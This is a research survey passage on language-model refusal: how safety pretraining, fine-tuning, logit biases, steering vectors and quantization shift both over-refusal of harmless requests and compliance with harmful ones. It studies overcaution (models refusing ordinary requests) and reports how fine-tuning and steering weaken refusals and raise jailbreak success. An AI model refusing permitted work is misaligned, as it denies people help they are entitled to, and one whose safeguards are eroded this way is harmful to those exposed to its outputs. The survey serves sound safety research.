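If later training can easily change how replies begin, one remedy is to teach the model about harm long before it learns to chat. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*. They varied the text used in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, then gave every version the same kind of safety training. All versions then looked safe, with almost no successful attacks. Next, they fine-tuned each version on GSM8K and tested it again.

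| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model less robust, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to such material. The researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, then steered the finished model away from continuations likely to produce that tag, which cut the rate to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

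These results suggest that refusal is more durable when a model learns it early, but they cover only one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. They also show that fine-tuning on GSM8K can weaken refusal, since it nearly quadrupled attack success in the version with ordinary pretraining. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest rise, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

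### Why refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Refusal can fall or rise after fine-tuning on data that includes the same harmless dataset, Alpaca. Training on Alpaca alone weakened refusal in every run by Cao and colleagues. When Xue and colleagues mixed Alpaca with harmful requests and refusals, the resulting model refused 90% of harmless requests. There are at least three competing explanations for why the refusals spread so widely to harmless requests.

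#### Similar prompts move together

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal by how one training example affects the model's response to another. In simplified form, let **g**(*h*) be the gradient of the model's refusal score on a harmful prompt *h*, meaning how much the score rises when each weight increases slightly. A small training step that makes the model refuse *h* moves the weights by *η* **g**(*h*), where *η* is the learning rate. The refusal score on another prompt *u* then changes by about

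*η* **g**(*u*) · **g**(*h*).

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the harmful prompt's gradient is (3, 1). The step raises that prompt's refusal score by 10*η*. A harmless prompt with similar wording might have a gradient of (2, 2), so its refusal score rises by 8*η*. The score of an unrelated prompt with a gradient of (0, 1) rises by only *η*.

Lu and colleagues estimated this similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the first two groups stayed high throughout safety training. Training therefore made the model refuse both groups more often without teaching it to tell them apart. Early in training, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt, "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", reached about 10%.

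Their remedy, called DCR, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones, and pushes the model's middle-layer activations for the two groups apart. The usual safety training follows, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 66% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, without DCR and 29% with it. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. If safe replies count as refusals, separation (*d′*) rose from about 1.2 to 2.1, so DCR did more than make the model less cautious. It also made the replies somewhat worse. A language-model judge preferred them to the plainly trained model's replies in 45.8% of comparisons. The XSTest results were even better, but those prompts were part of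 the training data.

An independent test was less favourable to DCR. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, applied DCR to three older chat models and compared it with plain safety training on five sets of harmless prompts. DCR gave less over-refusal in only 7 of the 15 comparisons, including all three on OR-Bench-Hard. Their plain safety training included some harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, which made it a stronger baseline.

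#### Harmless words become triggers

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "can you help me" and the ordinary task of making a video. If the model is trained to refuse this request, it may link all of it, including the harmless parts, with refusing. The researchers call these harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

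In the main test, the model still refused most of these harmless remainders. In a second test, the researchers trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and asked it ordinary user questions from a set called Koala. Its activations were closer to those for the triggers on questions it refused than on questions it answered.

Their remedy is to train on the triggers paired with helpful answers. For the version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 of these pairs cut refusals from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems and from 57% to 21% on the Koala questions. Closeness to the harmful prompts seems to matter, because looser rewordings of the same triggers left Koala refusals at 55 to 60%.

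The remedy reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, refusals stayed at or above their level before safety training on every test. With two other training methods, they fell below that level in only 2 of 10 comparisons. The paper nevertheless says that refusals fell below that level. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench also rose, from 1.4% with Alpaca to 8.0% with the matched examples. All these rates come from keyword lists.

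#### Refusals are too much alike

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, blame repetition in safety datasets, which pair many unsafe prompts with the same few refusal sentences. They measured the variety of the text by its entropy, which was 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instructions. Assuming the unit is bits, these values correspond to about 580 and 4,240 equally common tokens. By another measure, based on pairs of neighbouring tokens, general instructions were about four times as diverse as safety data.

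Liu and colleagues studied what repetition does inside the model using *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. As the share of safety data in training increased, more of the variation fell along a few directions. False refusals rose from 63% to 84% as that share went from 0% to 40%. The remedy adds a penalty during training when variation in the middle layers becomes too concentrated. It cut false refusals by more than 35 points while maintaining or improving scores on general benchmarks.

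The models already refused 63% of the harmless test prompts when the mix contained no safety data, so repetitive safety data can explain at most the remaining 21 points. The remedy lowered the refusal rate by more than that, which suggests that it acts on something broader than the effect of repeated refusals. The headline results cover false refusals and general ability but not harmful compliance, so the penalty may have made the model less cautious overall.

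### Do the three accounts conflict?

The accounts mostly describe different parts of the same process. Training adds up the gradients from many harmful examples. If the refusals in those examples are nearly identical, the gradients should point in similar directions and reinforce each other. How much the combined update changes the model's response to a harmless prompt depends on how similar that prompt's gradient is to the total. Sharing words with the harmful examples is one thing that could make it similar.

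Measurements by Chen and colleagues support this combined picture. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from harmful examples were similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, while gradients from harmless examples varied more. The harmful gradients were also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike than to the gradient for answering it. Their method, GOAL, therefore removes the part of each look-alike's training update that lies along these directions. It also pushes the activations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart.

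Three of the remedies have results on OR-Bench-Hard. The table compares each with plain safety training of the same model. The harmful prompts and judges differ between studies, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Model | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmful or non-refusing replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 28% → 19% |
| DCR | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
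| DCR | Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Matched examples | Llama 3, refusals removed | 100% → 59% | 1% → 8% |
| Matched examples | Qwen2.5-7B, refusals removed | 100% → 52% | 0% → 5% |
| GOAL | Gemma-7B | 42% → 30% | 4% → 3% |
| GOAL | Llama-2-7B | 34% → 23% | 4% → 4% |
| GOAL | Llama-2-13B | 41% → 27% | 3% → 3% |

The accounts conflict over the main cause of over-refusal. If it is repetition, varying the wording of the refusals should remove most of the over-refusal, even if the harmful prompts stay the same. If it is triggers, varied refusals should help little, and matched harmless examples should help a lot. Nobody seems to have tried both changes in one experiment. Four versions of the same training run would be enough to start, combining uniform or varied refusals with generic or matched harmless examples. Measuring gradient similarity in each version would also test Lu and colleagues'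 account, which would be incomplete if over-refusal fell while the similarity stayed the same.

Each account has trouble explaining some of the existing results. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's safe prompts, with helpful answers, to the safety training. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals fell from 66% to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B but did not fall in the other two models. Defenders of the trigger account can reply that XSTest's prompts did not match the harmful ones used in training. They have more difficulty explaining the 96% refusal rate on school mathematics, since those problems share few words or tasks with harmful requests. That result looks more like a general drop in the threshold for refusing. Yet 248 matched examples almost eliminated those refusals, which neither of the other accounts obviously predicts.

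### Is there a safe direction in which to update the weights?

Another line of work looks for an explanation in the weights, whatever the data. *AsFT* defines an *alignment direction* as the weights of a chat model minus those of the base model it came from:

**d** = **θ**(chat) − **θ**(base).

Any fine-tuning update can be split into a part along this direction, **d**, and a part perpendicular to it. The paper reports that a model can move a long way along **d** and stay safe, but quickly becomes unsafe when it moves in the direction of an update from harmful training data. Because that harmful direction is almost perpendicular to **d**, the paper proposes penalising the whole perpendicular part of every update during fine-tuning.

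The experiment supports the claim that some directions away from the alignment direction, **d**, damage safety quickly, but not that leaving **d** is dangerous in general. Harmful updates were at an angle of 89.96 degrees to **d** (a cosine similarity of about 0.0006), and random directions were at 89.51 degrees (0.0085). In a space with so many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any other, so the angle is little help in telling whether an update is harmful. Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate a fair amount of movement in random directions, so most directions away from **d** seem not to damage safety quickly.

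The penalty itself may still be useful. When harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, it cut harmful outputs from 17.6% to 4.0%. With only harmless data, it cut them from 2.4% to 1.6%, but the starting rate was too low to show much benefit. Nearly all of an update can be perpendicular to **d**, so the penalty may work largely by keeping the model close to the original.

### How much do the data, the model and the seed decide?

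A standard analysis of variance on the 105 LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, which their paper does not include, gives a rough breakdown of why harmful compliance changed more in some runs than in others. The dataset accounts for about 47% of the variance, the model for 20%, the particular pairing of the two for 27%, and the seed for the remaining 6%. These shares depend on the five datasets chosen, and the model and the pairing would account for more without GSM8K and MedQA.

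The direction of the change is more predictable than its size. All 63 runs on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca raised harmful compliance, whatever the model or seed. The runs on task data changed it by between −5.6 and +3.8 points, except for OLMo-2-13B on GSM8K. The seed mostly affects how large the rise is, but that can determine whether a run passes the 10-point threshold for weakened refusal. Of the 40 pairings of model and dataset, counting those for the eighth model, 4 had some seeds that passed the threshold and others that didn't.

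The effect of safety training depends on the starting model as well as the data. Chen and colleagues used plain training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with refusals for 200 harmful requests and helpful answers for 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The model had been very cautious, answering only 26% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. After training it answered 66%, while its safety score on one set of harmful requests stayed at 96%. The same training slightly reduced the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Gemma-7B answered, from 62% to 58%. Adding refusals to the training data therefore doesn't always increase over-refusal, particularly when the data also include helpful answers to similar but harmless requests.

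The evidence on whether these changes come from the threshold or from separation is clearer for safety training than for harmless data. Lu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Maini and colleagues all tested both harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues, Fraser and colleagues, Vishnubhotla and colleagues and *AsFT* judged replies only to harmful ones. A model that complies more after training on Alpaca may also have stopped refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would point to a higher threshold. If it still refuses those as often as before, its separation has fallen. Cao and colleagues already ran XSTest's prompts through all 138 copies to read their activations, so generating and labelling the replies would be a fairly easy way to find out.

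## What do token biases and steering do to both failures?

Compression and fine-tuning change refusal as a side effect, but a developer can also change it on purpose. A logit bias raises or lowers the scores of chosen output tokens, and steering adds a vector to the model's activations. A developer can use either tool to push the model toward refusing or toward complying, which usually reduces one failure and increases the other.

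### The arithmetic of a logit bias

Suppose a model opens every reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for answering, with scores *z*ᵣ and *z*ₐ. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the refusing token a probability of

*p* = exp(*z*ᵣ) / [exp(*z*ᵣ) + exp(*z*ₐ)].

The odds of refusing, *p*/(1 − *p*), are therefore exp(*z*ᵣ − *z*ₐ). Adding *b* to *z*ᵣ multiplies the odds by *e*ᵇ, or equivalently adds *b* to the log-odds. With only two tokens, the log-odds are the prompt's margin.

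If the refusing token has a probability of 95% on a harmful prompt and 5% on a harmless one, its odds are 19 and 1/19. A bias of +2 multiplies both by about 7.4, to about 140 and 0.39.

| Bias | Refusal, harmful prompt | Refusal, harmless prompt | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 72.0% | 0.7% | 5.9 |
| 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| +2 | 99.3% | 28.0% | 5.9 |

The gap stays the same, so the bias moves the threshold and leaves separation unchanged. Here a bias of +2 adds 4 points of correct refusal and 23 points of over-refusal. (Calculating *d′* from these percentages would show a small fall, from 3.29 to 3.04, with either bias. That fall arises because *d′* assumes bell curves, while a logit bias shifts log-odds evenly.)

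### Why one bias affects models differently

If the model always picks the top-scoring token, a bias of +2 toward refusal changes its response only to prompts whose margins lie between −2 and 0. If 20% of harmless prompts fall in that range for one model and 2% for another, the same bias adds 20 percentage points of over-refusal to the first and 2 to the second. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful prompt, the bias can barely reduce its harmful compliance.

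Ordinary chat models also have no dedicated refusal token. According to *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. Harmless replies can also begin with "I", and a logit bias normally applies at every position, so biasing that word would distort much more than refusals. Longer phrases are more specific but miss some refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that "I can't" accounts for about 88% of refusals in Llama-3.2-3B.

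Refusal words track harm more closely in some models than in others. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) classified prompts using only the probabilities of common refusal openings. In Qwen3-8B, this flagged 93.2% of harmful prompts and 7.0% of harmless ones. The same 22 tokens worked poorly in Qwen2-7B because that model's openings for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more. A bias on those tokens would therefore be much less selective in Qwen2-7B.

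### A token trained for the purpose

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to begin each reply with either a refusing or an answering token. The model refuses when the refusing token's probability exceeds an adjustable threshold *T*. With only two tokens, this is equivalent to adding a bias *b* to the refusing token's logit and picking the top token, where *T* = 1/(1 + *e*ᵇ). A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a bias of about 2.2.

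Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised wrong refusals of answerable prompts from 13.3% to 22.8%, while refusals of unsafe requests could rise only from 99.5% to 100%. Another version had five refusing tokens, one for each reason to refuse. The researchers lowered the threshold for only two of them, the tokens for questions that treat the model as a person and for questions with no definite answer. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in the first category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the second, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Adding a logit bias of 4 to the same two tokens improved the overall F1 score by nearly as much as lowering their thresholds did.

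The token influences the reply but does not fully determine it. The judge labelled as refusals 46 of the 323 replies that opened with the answering token. The token also does not replace better training. Adding answerable requests that resemble unsafe ones to the training data cut wrong refusals from 32.9% to 13.3% and left refusals of unsafe requests at 99.5%. Moving the threshold alone could not have produced this gain.

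Later work has tried to get similar control without a trained token, or after the first token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects refusals from the model's first generation step and needs no list of refusal words. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to emit a warning token whenever harmful content appears or is about to appear, so the check still works after a compliant opening. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) replaces the constant bias with one calculated for each prompt. It runs the model with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal, and uses the difference in token probabilities to find the tokens tied to refusing. *RISA* (2026) first checks whether the model has refused, because correcting every reply without this check harmed both safety and usefulness.

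*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) is a method for preserving refusals when a model samples at a high temperature. Its results look like a pure threshold adjustment. In Qwen3.5-9B, high-temperature sampling lowered refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 97.0% to 95.9% and raised answers to harmless ones from 69.0% to 73.0%. The method changed these figures to 96.7% and 67.9%. If every unanswered harmless request counts as a refusal, *d′* is between 2.3 and 2.4 in all three cases.

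### Steering and its dose

Steering changes an activation **x** to **x** + *α***v**, where **v** is the chosen vector and *α* is the dose. For a small dose, a prompt's margin changes by about *α* **g** · **v**, where **g** is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation. Steering would act just like a logit bias if **g** · **v** were the same for every prompt, but **g** · **v** usually varies between prompts, so steering can change separation as well as the threshold.

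In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both the margin and the replies. Their margin compares the model's scores for a set of first words that begin refusals with its scores for a set that begin compliant replies. They then steered two models with the same standardised dose in each direction and counted the harmless requests that got no substantive answer.

| Model | No steering | Toward refusal | Toward compliance |
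|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 32.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 12.5% | 3.7% |

The push toward refusal raised the average margin less in Llama (0.85) than in Qwen (1.10), yet it added about twice as many unhelpful replies in Llama. One would expect this if more of Llama's harmless prompts had margins just below zero. Stronger pushes toward compliance also increased harmful compliance.

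Joad and colleagues published fuller dose curves. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at different doses of their general safety direction. Doses can be compared only within the same model.

| Model and dose | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 0 | 44% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, 0.5 | 49% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B, 1 | 58% | 31% |
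| Llama-3-8B, 2.5 | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 10 | 95% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 30 | 97% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 60 | 100% | 99% |

Both rates rise together, and the gap between them is widest at an intermediate dose. Joad and colleagues say the gap measures how selective the steering is. But a pure threshold shift would produce the same pattern, since *H* − *F* peaks at *c* = 0. Gemma's separation does seem to have worsened, though. Between doses of 10 and 30, *d′* fell for all eleven directions tested, including a drop from about 2.3 to 1.7 for this one.

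The start of each curve is less reliable. Joad and colleagues state that both of Gemma's rates begin at 50% because they chose the prompts to produce that rate. If so, a small push toward refusal halved over-refusal, which is hard to believe. They also chose Llama's prompts to give 50%, but the measured rates at zero dose were 44% and 26%, so Gemma's over-refusal probably also started well below 50%. The Llama figures are themselves approximate, because the accuracy figures printed beside Llama's rates do not follow from those rates.

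The directions also differed in how much they raised refusals. At a dose of 30, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts when steered along the direction for incomplete questions and 82% when steered along the direction for professional advice. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering raised refusals most in Llama models and least in Gemma models.

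Steering too strongly can reverse the effect. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B along features that a separate network had extracted from their activations. Refusals of unsafe requests peaked at a steering strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, reaching 90 to 95% in the larger model, then fell almost to zero at higher strengths. Refusals of safe requests also rose, to about 52% on XSTest in the larger model.

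The fall at high doses probably reflects broken text more than willingness to help. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a keyword list agreed with an independent judge on only half of the replies at the highest dose, because the model had begun to repeat itself. Results at high doses therefore depend heavily on how the replies are judged.

Steering one model moves its two error rates in opposite directions, but models that have more of one error do not tend to have less of the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (*r* = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. If the models had differed only in threshold, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones.

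### Correcting a refusal vector

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, tried to keep the protection a refusal vector gives without worsening responses to harmless requests. Their method starts from an ordinary refusal vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, keeping its length fixed. The adjusted vector should produce the same later-layer activations as the original vector on harmful prompts, and the same ones as the unsteered model on harmless prompts.

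They tested the result on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones that touch on sensitive topics.

| Model | Attack success | Full answers to harmless requests | Outright refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 56.3% | 4.7% |
| With refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| With corrected vector | 27.5% | 61.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 43.7% | 43.4% |
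| With refusal vector | 15.3% | 39.0% | 48.1% |
| With corrected vector | 20.3% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

In Qwen, the refusal vector turned many full answers into partial ones, so counting only outright refusals would miss most of the loss. The correction restored more full answers than the vector had removed, but it also removed 13.4 of the 18.4 points of protection. In Llama, the correction recovered 2.0 of the 4.7 points of lost full answers and removed half of the protection.

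The corrected vector's effects look mostly like those of a smaller dose of the original refusal vector. Calculated from outright refusals on both prompt sets, Qwen's *d′* is 2.1 unsteered, 2.3 with the original vector and 2.2 with the corrected one, differences that could be due to chance. Its threshold *c* is 0.61 unsteered, 0.06 with the original vector and 0.49 with the corrected one. The corrected Qwen did give more full answers than the unsteered model while resisting more attacks, which is some sign of a real improvement, but each gain is only 16 prompts. The published table does not include the natural comparison, a weaker dose of the original vector that allows the same attack success.

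### Steering against over-refusal

Other researchers steer overly cautious models to refuse less, so that they are more useful. Subtracting the general refusal direction does this poorly. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the model's representations of harmless prompts it wrongly refused lay among those of prompts it answered, rather than far along the refusal direction. Weakening that direction would therefore mainly remove refusals of harmful requests.

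Goyal and Daumé made the broadest comparison in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, testing five methods on four models. They adapted or chose every method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. One method, partial orthogonalization, finds the direction associated with false refusals, removes the part it shares with the direction for true refusals, and erases only the remainder. The table gives its results. Replies count as safe if Llama Guard 2 does not flag them as harmful.

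| Model | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Steering reduced safety on jailbreaks in every model, and the other four methods reduced it too. A test with only the first two columns would miss this and suggest that steering had greatly improved separation. Goyal and Daumé found that adding a jailbreak prefix moves a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests. A push that makes the model answer borderline harmless prompts therefore also makes it answer disguised harmful ones. Plain harmful requests probably have larger margins, so the model still refuses them after the same push.

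How they set the dose may have contributed. They chose the dose that maximised the gap between compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming and compliance with harmful prompts. This score weights both failures equally, and they tuned the dose without jailbreaks. They also didn't test harmless prompts with the same jailbreak prefixes, so it is unclear whether separation fell for prompts of that style or only the threshold moved.

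More targeted corrections seem to recover less. Miao and colleagues built one for harmless requests that open with a statement of distress. In Qwen3-8B, adding that statement raised the rate of unhelpful replies from 5.7% to 22.9%. Steering against the average shift it caused lowered the rate only to 18.8%, compared with 21.4% for a random control.

Researchers can make such trade-offs easier to judge by setting a limit on one failure rate in advance. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits weights to make a model refuse a chosen category of request, treats any result with more than 10% over-refusal as unfit for deployment. Two of the competing methods refused more of the harmful requests in several tests but exceeded that limit.

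### Chosen and unchosen signs

In quantization, the sign of the linear shift, *L*, depends on how the rounding errors add up, and developers usually learn it only by testing. Someone who builds a refusal vector deliberately aligns it with refusal, which makes the linear effect large and fixes its sign. Miao and colleagues' random control direction moved Llama's average margin by +0.30, or by −0.29 when reversed, about a third as much as the chosen direction. Unlike noise that the software resamples at each step, a fixed random push can therefore also have a consistent sign, but that sign is set by chance.

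Steering meant to change some other behavior can also change refusal. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B to be more willing to accept correction and shutdown, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 28.7% to 45.0%.

A token bias or steering vector whose effect on refusal has a known direction could in principle offset an unwanted threshold shift, such as the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's shift on jailbreak-style prompts. It could not repair a loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests, as in DeepSeek-7B with a 3-bit attention cache, because moving that model's threshold would only reduce one failure by increasing the other. Each compressed copy would also need its own setting, since different 4-bit methods shifted the same Llama model by different amounts in Kaya's tests.

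## Can the direction be predicted before testing?

Before quantizing a model, a developer might want to predict how many replies will change, which prompts will be affected, and whether refusals will become more or less common. Published predictors do fairly well on the first two but poorly on the third, the direction of the change. Direction is easier to predict for fine-tuning, where it mostly depends on whether the training examples contain refusals, and for steering, where the developer chooses it. Most research on predictors concerns quantization.

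### The margin account

One explanation of changed decisions starts from each prompt's margin, its score for refusing minus its score for complying. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama put it in a simple form in 2026, after studying sixteen language models. As Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe it in *Sirius-Tiamat*, quantization changes every margin in roughly the same way:

new margin ≈ slope × old margin + offset.

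A slope below 1 shrinks all the margins. A positive offset pushes every prompt toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance. No straight line fits every prompt, so there is also some noise.

To illustrate the effect of each part with invented numbers, suppose the original model's margins average +3 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.

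| Slope | Offset | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 91.0% | 9.0% | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 85.6% | 14.4% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 96.3% | 18.6% | 2.7 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −1 | 81.4% | 3.7% | 2.7 | +0.45 |

Halving the margins changes no labels by itself, because a positive margin stays positive. It weakens separation because the noise doesn't shrink too. An offset leaves separation at 2.7 but moves the threshold, so its sign determines whether the model becomes more cautious or less guarded. A smaller slope and a negative offset both lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts, so a test with only those prompts can't distinguish the two changes.

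Khan and Tiwari fitted the formula to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that takes a text and a question and picks one of several options. They fitted the line on half of 1,494 items and used it to predict how many decisions would change on the other half. Laya does not chat or refuse requests, so its results only illustrate the method.

| Weights | Slope | Offset | Noise | Decisions changed | Predicted |
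|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 6-bit | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 4-bit | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |

The predictions are close, but the margins hardly shrank. Wu and colleagues usually found slopes below 1, so the two studies disagree about how rounding affects margins. The formula failed when Khan and Tiwari deleted layers instead of rounding weights. After they removed the top eight layers, it predicted that 11.6% of decisions would change, but only 2.4% did.

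Khan and Tiwari measured each margin in favour of whichever option the original model had chosen. Laya's negative offsets therefore show that compression lowered the margins for the original choices, not that it shifted the model toward a particular answer. In a chat model, a similar offset would push refused prompts toward compliance and answered prompts toward refusal, which would weaken the separation between them and leave the threshold roughly where it was. To predict the direction, a researcher has to measure the margin as refusing minus complying on every prompt.

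Fitting the line also requires margins from both models, so someone has to build and run the compressed copy. Measuring the margin at the first token of the reply takes little compute but can miss a shift that appears later. For instance, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit shift was clearest once Kaya had supplied several compliant tokens. Margins on prepared replies can also mislead. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language model that learned to rank prepared refusals above prepared harmful answers almost perfectly, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own replies.

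### Which prompts are at risk

The original model's margins are a good guide to which decisions will change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score replies so that training can favour the better ones. Across 30 pairings of a model with a quantizer, 88.9 to 100% of the changed decisions had original margins within two standard deviations of zero, using the standard deviation of that model's quantization noise. Predictions from margins were less accurate for language models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge, 23.6% of decisions were predicted to change, but 37.6% did, including some with large margins.

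Refusals seem to follow the same pattern. According to Kaya's summary, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise and found that the refusals that broke were the weakest, although the noise model predicted too few changes overall. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports that, across 50 quantized models, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

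Different quantization methods also tend to degrade a model's performance on the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors of paired methods. The size of the original model's activations partly predicted which texts would have larger errors. But two methods can degrade performance on the same prompts and still shift the model's responses in different directions, one toward refusal and the other toward compliance.

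A small margin shows that a decision could easily change, but not whether the overall refusal rate will rise or fall. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) followed about 100,000 token choices in each of two models as they solved mathematics problems. When a choice that changed was compared with one that did not, the changed choice had the smaller original margin 98.7% of the time in one model and 93.9% in the other. Yet only 47% and 51% of near ties changed, so even a near tie was about as likely to stay the same as to change.

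The net shift in refusals depends on how many prompts' margins cross zero in each direction. On Kaya's jailbreak prompts, most of the Llama-3.2-3B labels that changed at 4 bits moved toward non-compliance, whereas unbiased noise should have left compliance roughly unchanged. In the margin account, this looks like a positive offset, which no one could have predicted from the original model's margins.

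Margins may be less useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, because the original model's probe scores in the study by Cao and colleagues barely predicted which harmful requests the fine-tuned model would comply with.

### Looking inside the compressed model

Pushing a model's activations along the refusal direction changes how often it refuses, so movement along that direction might predict its behaviour. Kaya measured this movement just before the models generated their next token, comparing each altered build with the original on the same prompt. Positive numbers in the table mean movement toward refusal.

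| | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compliance at 4 bits (points) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Movement, 4-bit copy | −0.80 | +0.13 |
| Movement, mirrored error | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Movement, doubled error | −2.16 | −0.33 |
| Rank correlation with compliance, all builds | −0.44 (15 builds) | −0.54 (14 builds) |

The activations of both 4-bit copies shifted in the direction that matched their behaviour, and the mirrored errors shifted them the opposite way. But similar shifts occurred in builds that behaved normally. One Gaussian error shifted Qwen's activations by −0.66 and the MXFP4 format shifted them by −0.61, and neither made the model more compliant. With a free start, Qwen's ordinary 4-bit copy shifted even further, by −1.42, with no significant change in compliance. Llama's doubled error shifted its activations toward compliance, yet caused the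 largest fall in compliance of any Llama build.

Only Llama's correlation is statistically significant, and only just (*p* = 0.047). Several of the builds contain scaled copies of the same rounding error, so they are not independent tests. A developer who used this measurement to predict the direction would probably do somewhat better than chance, but would get many false alarms.

Kadadekar checked whether the refusal direction itself had changed. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, even where refusals had dropped sharply. Both can be true because cosine similarity measures only whether the direction still points the same way. Refusal should depend on how far along that direction a prompt's activations lie, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

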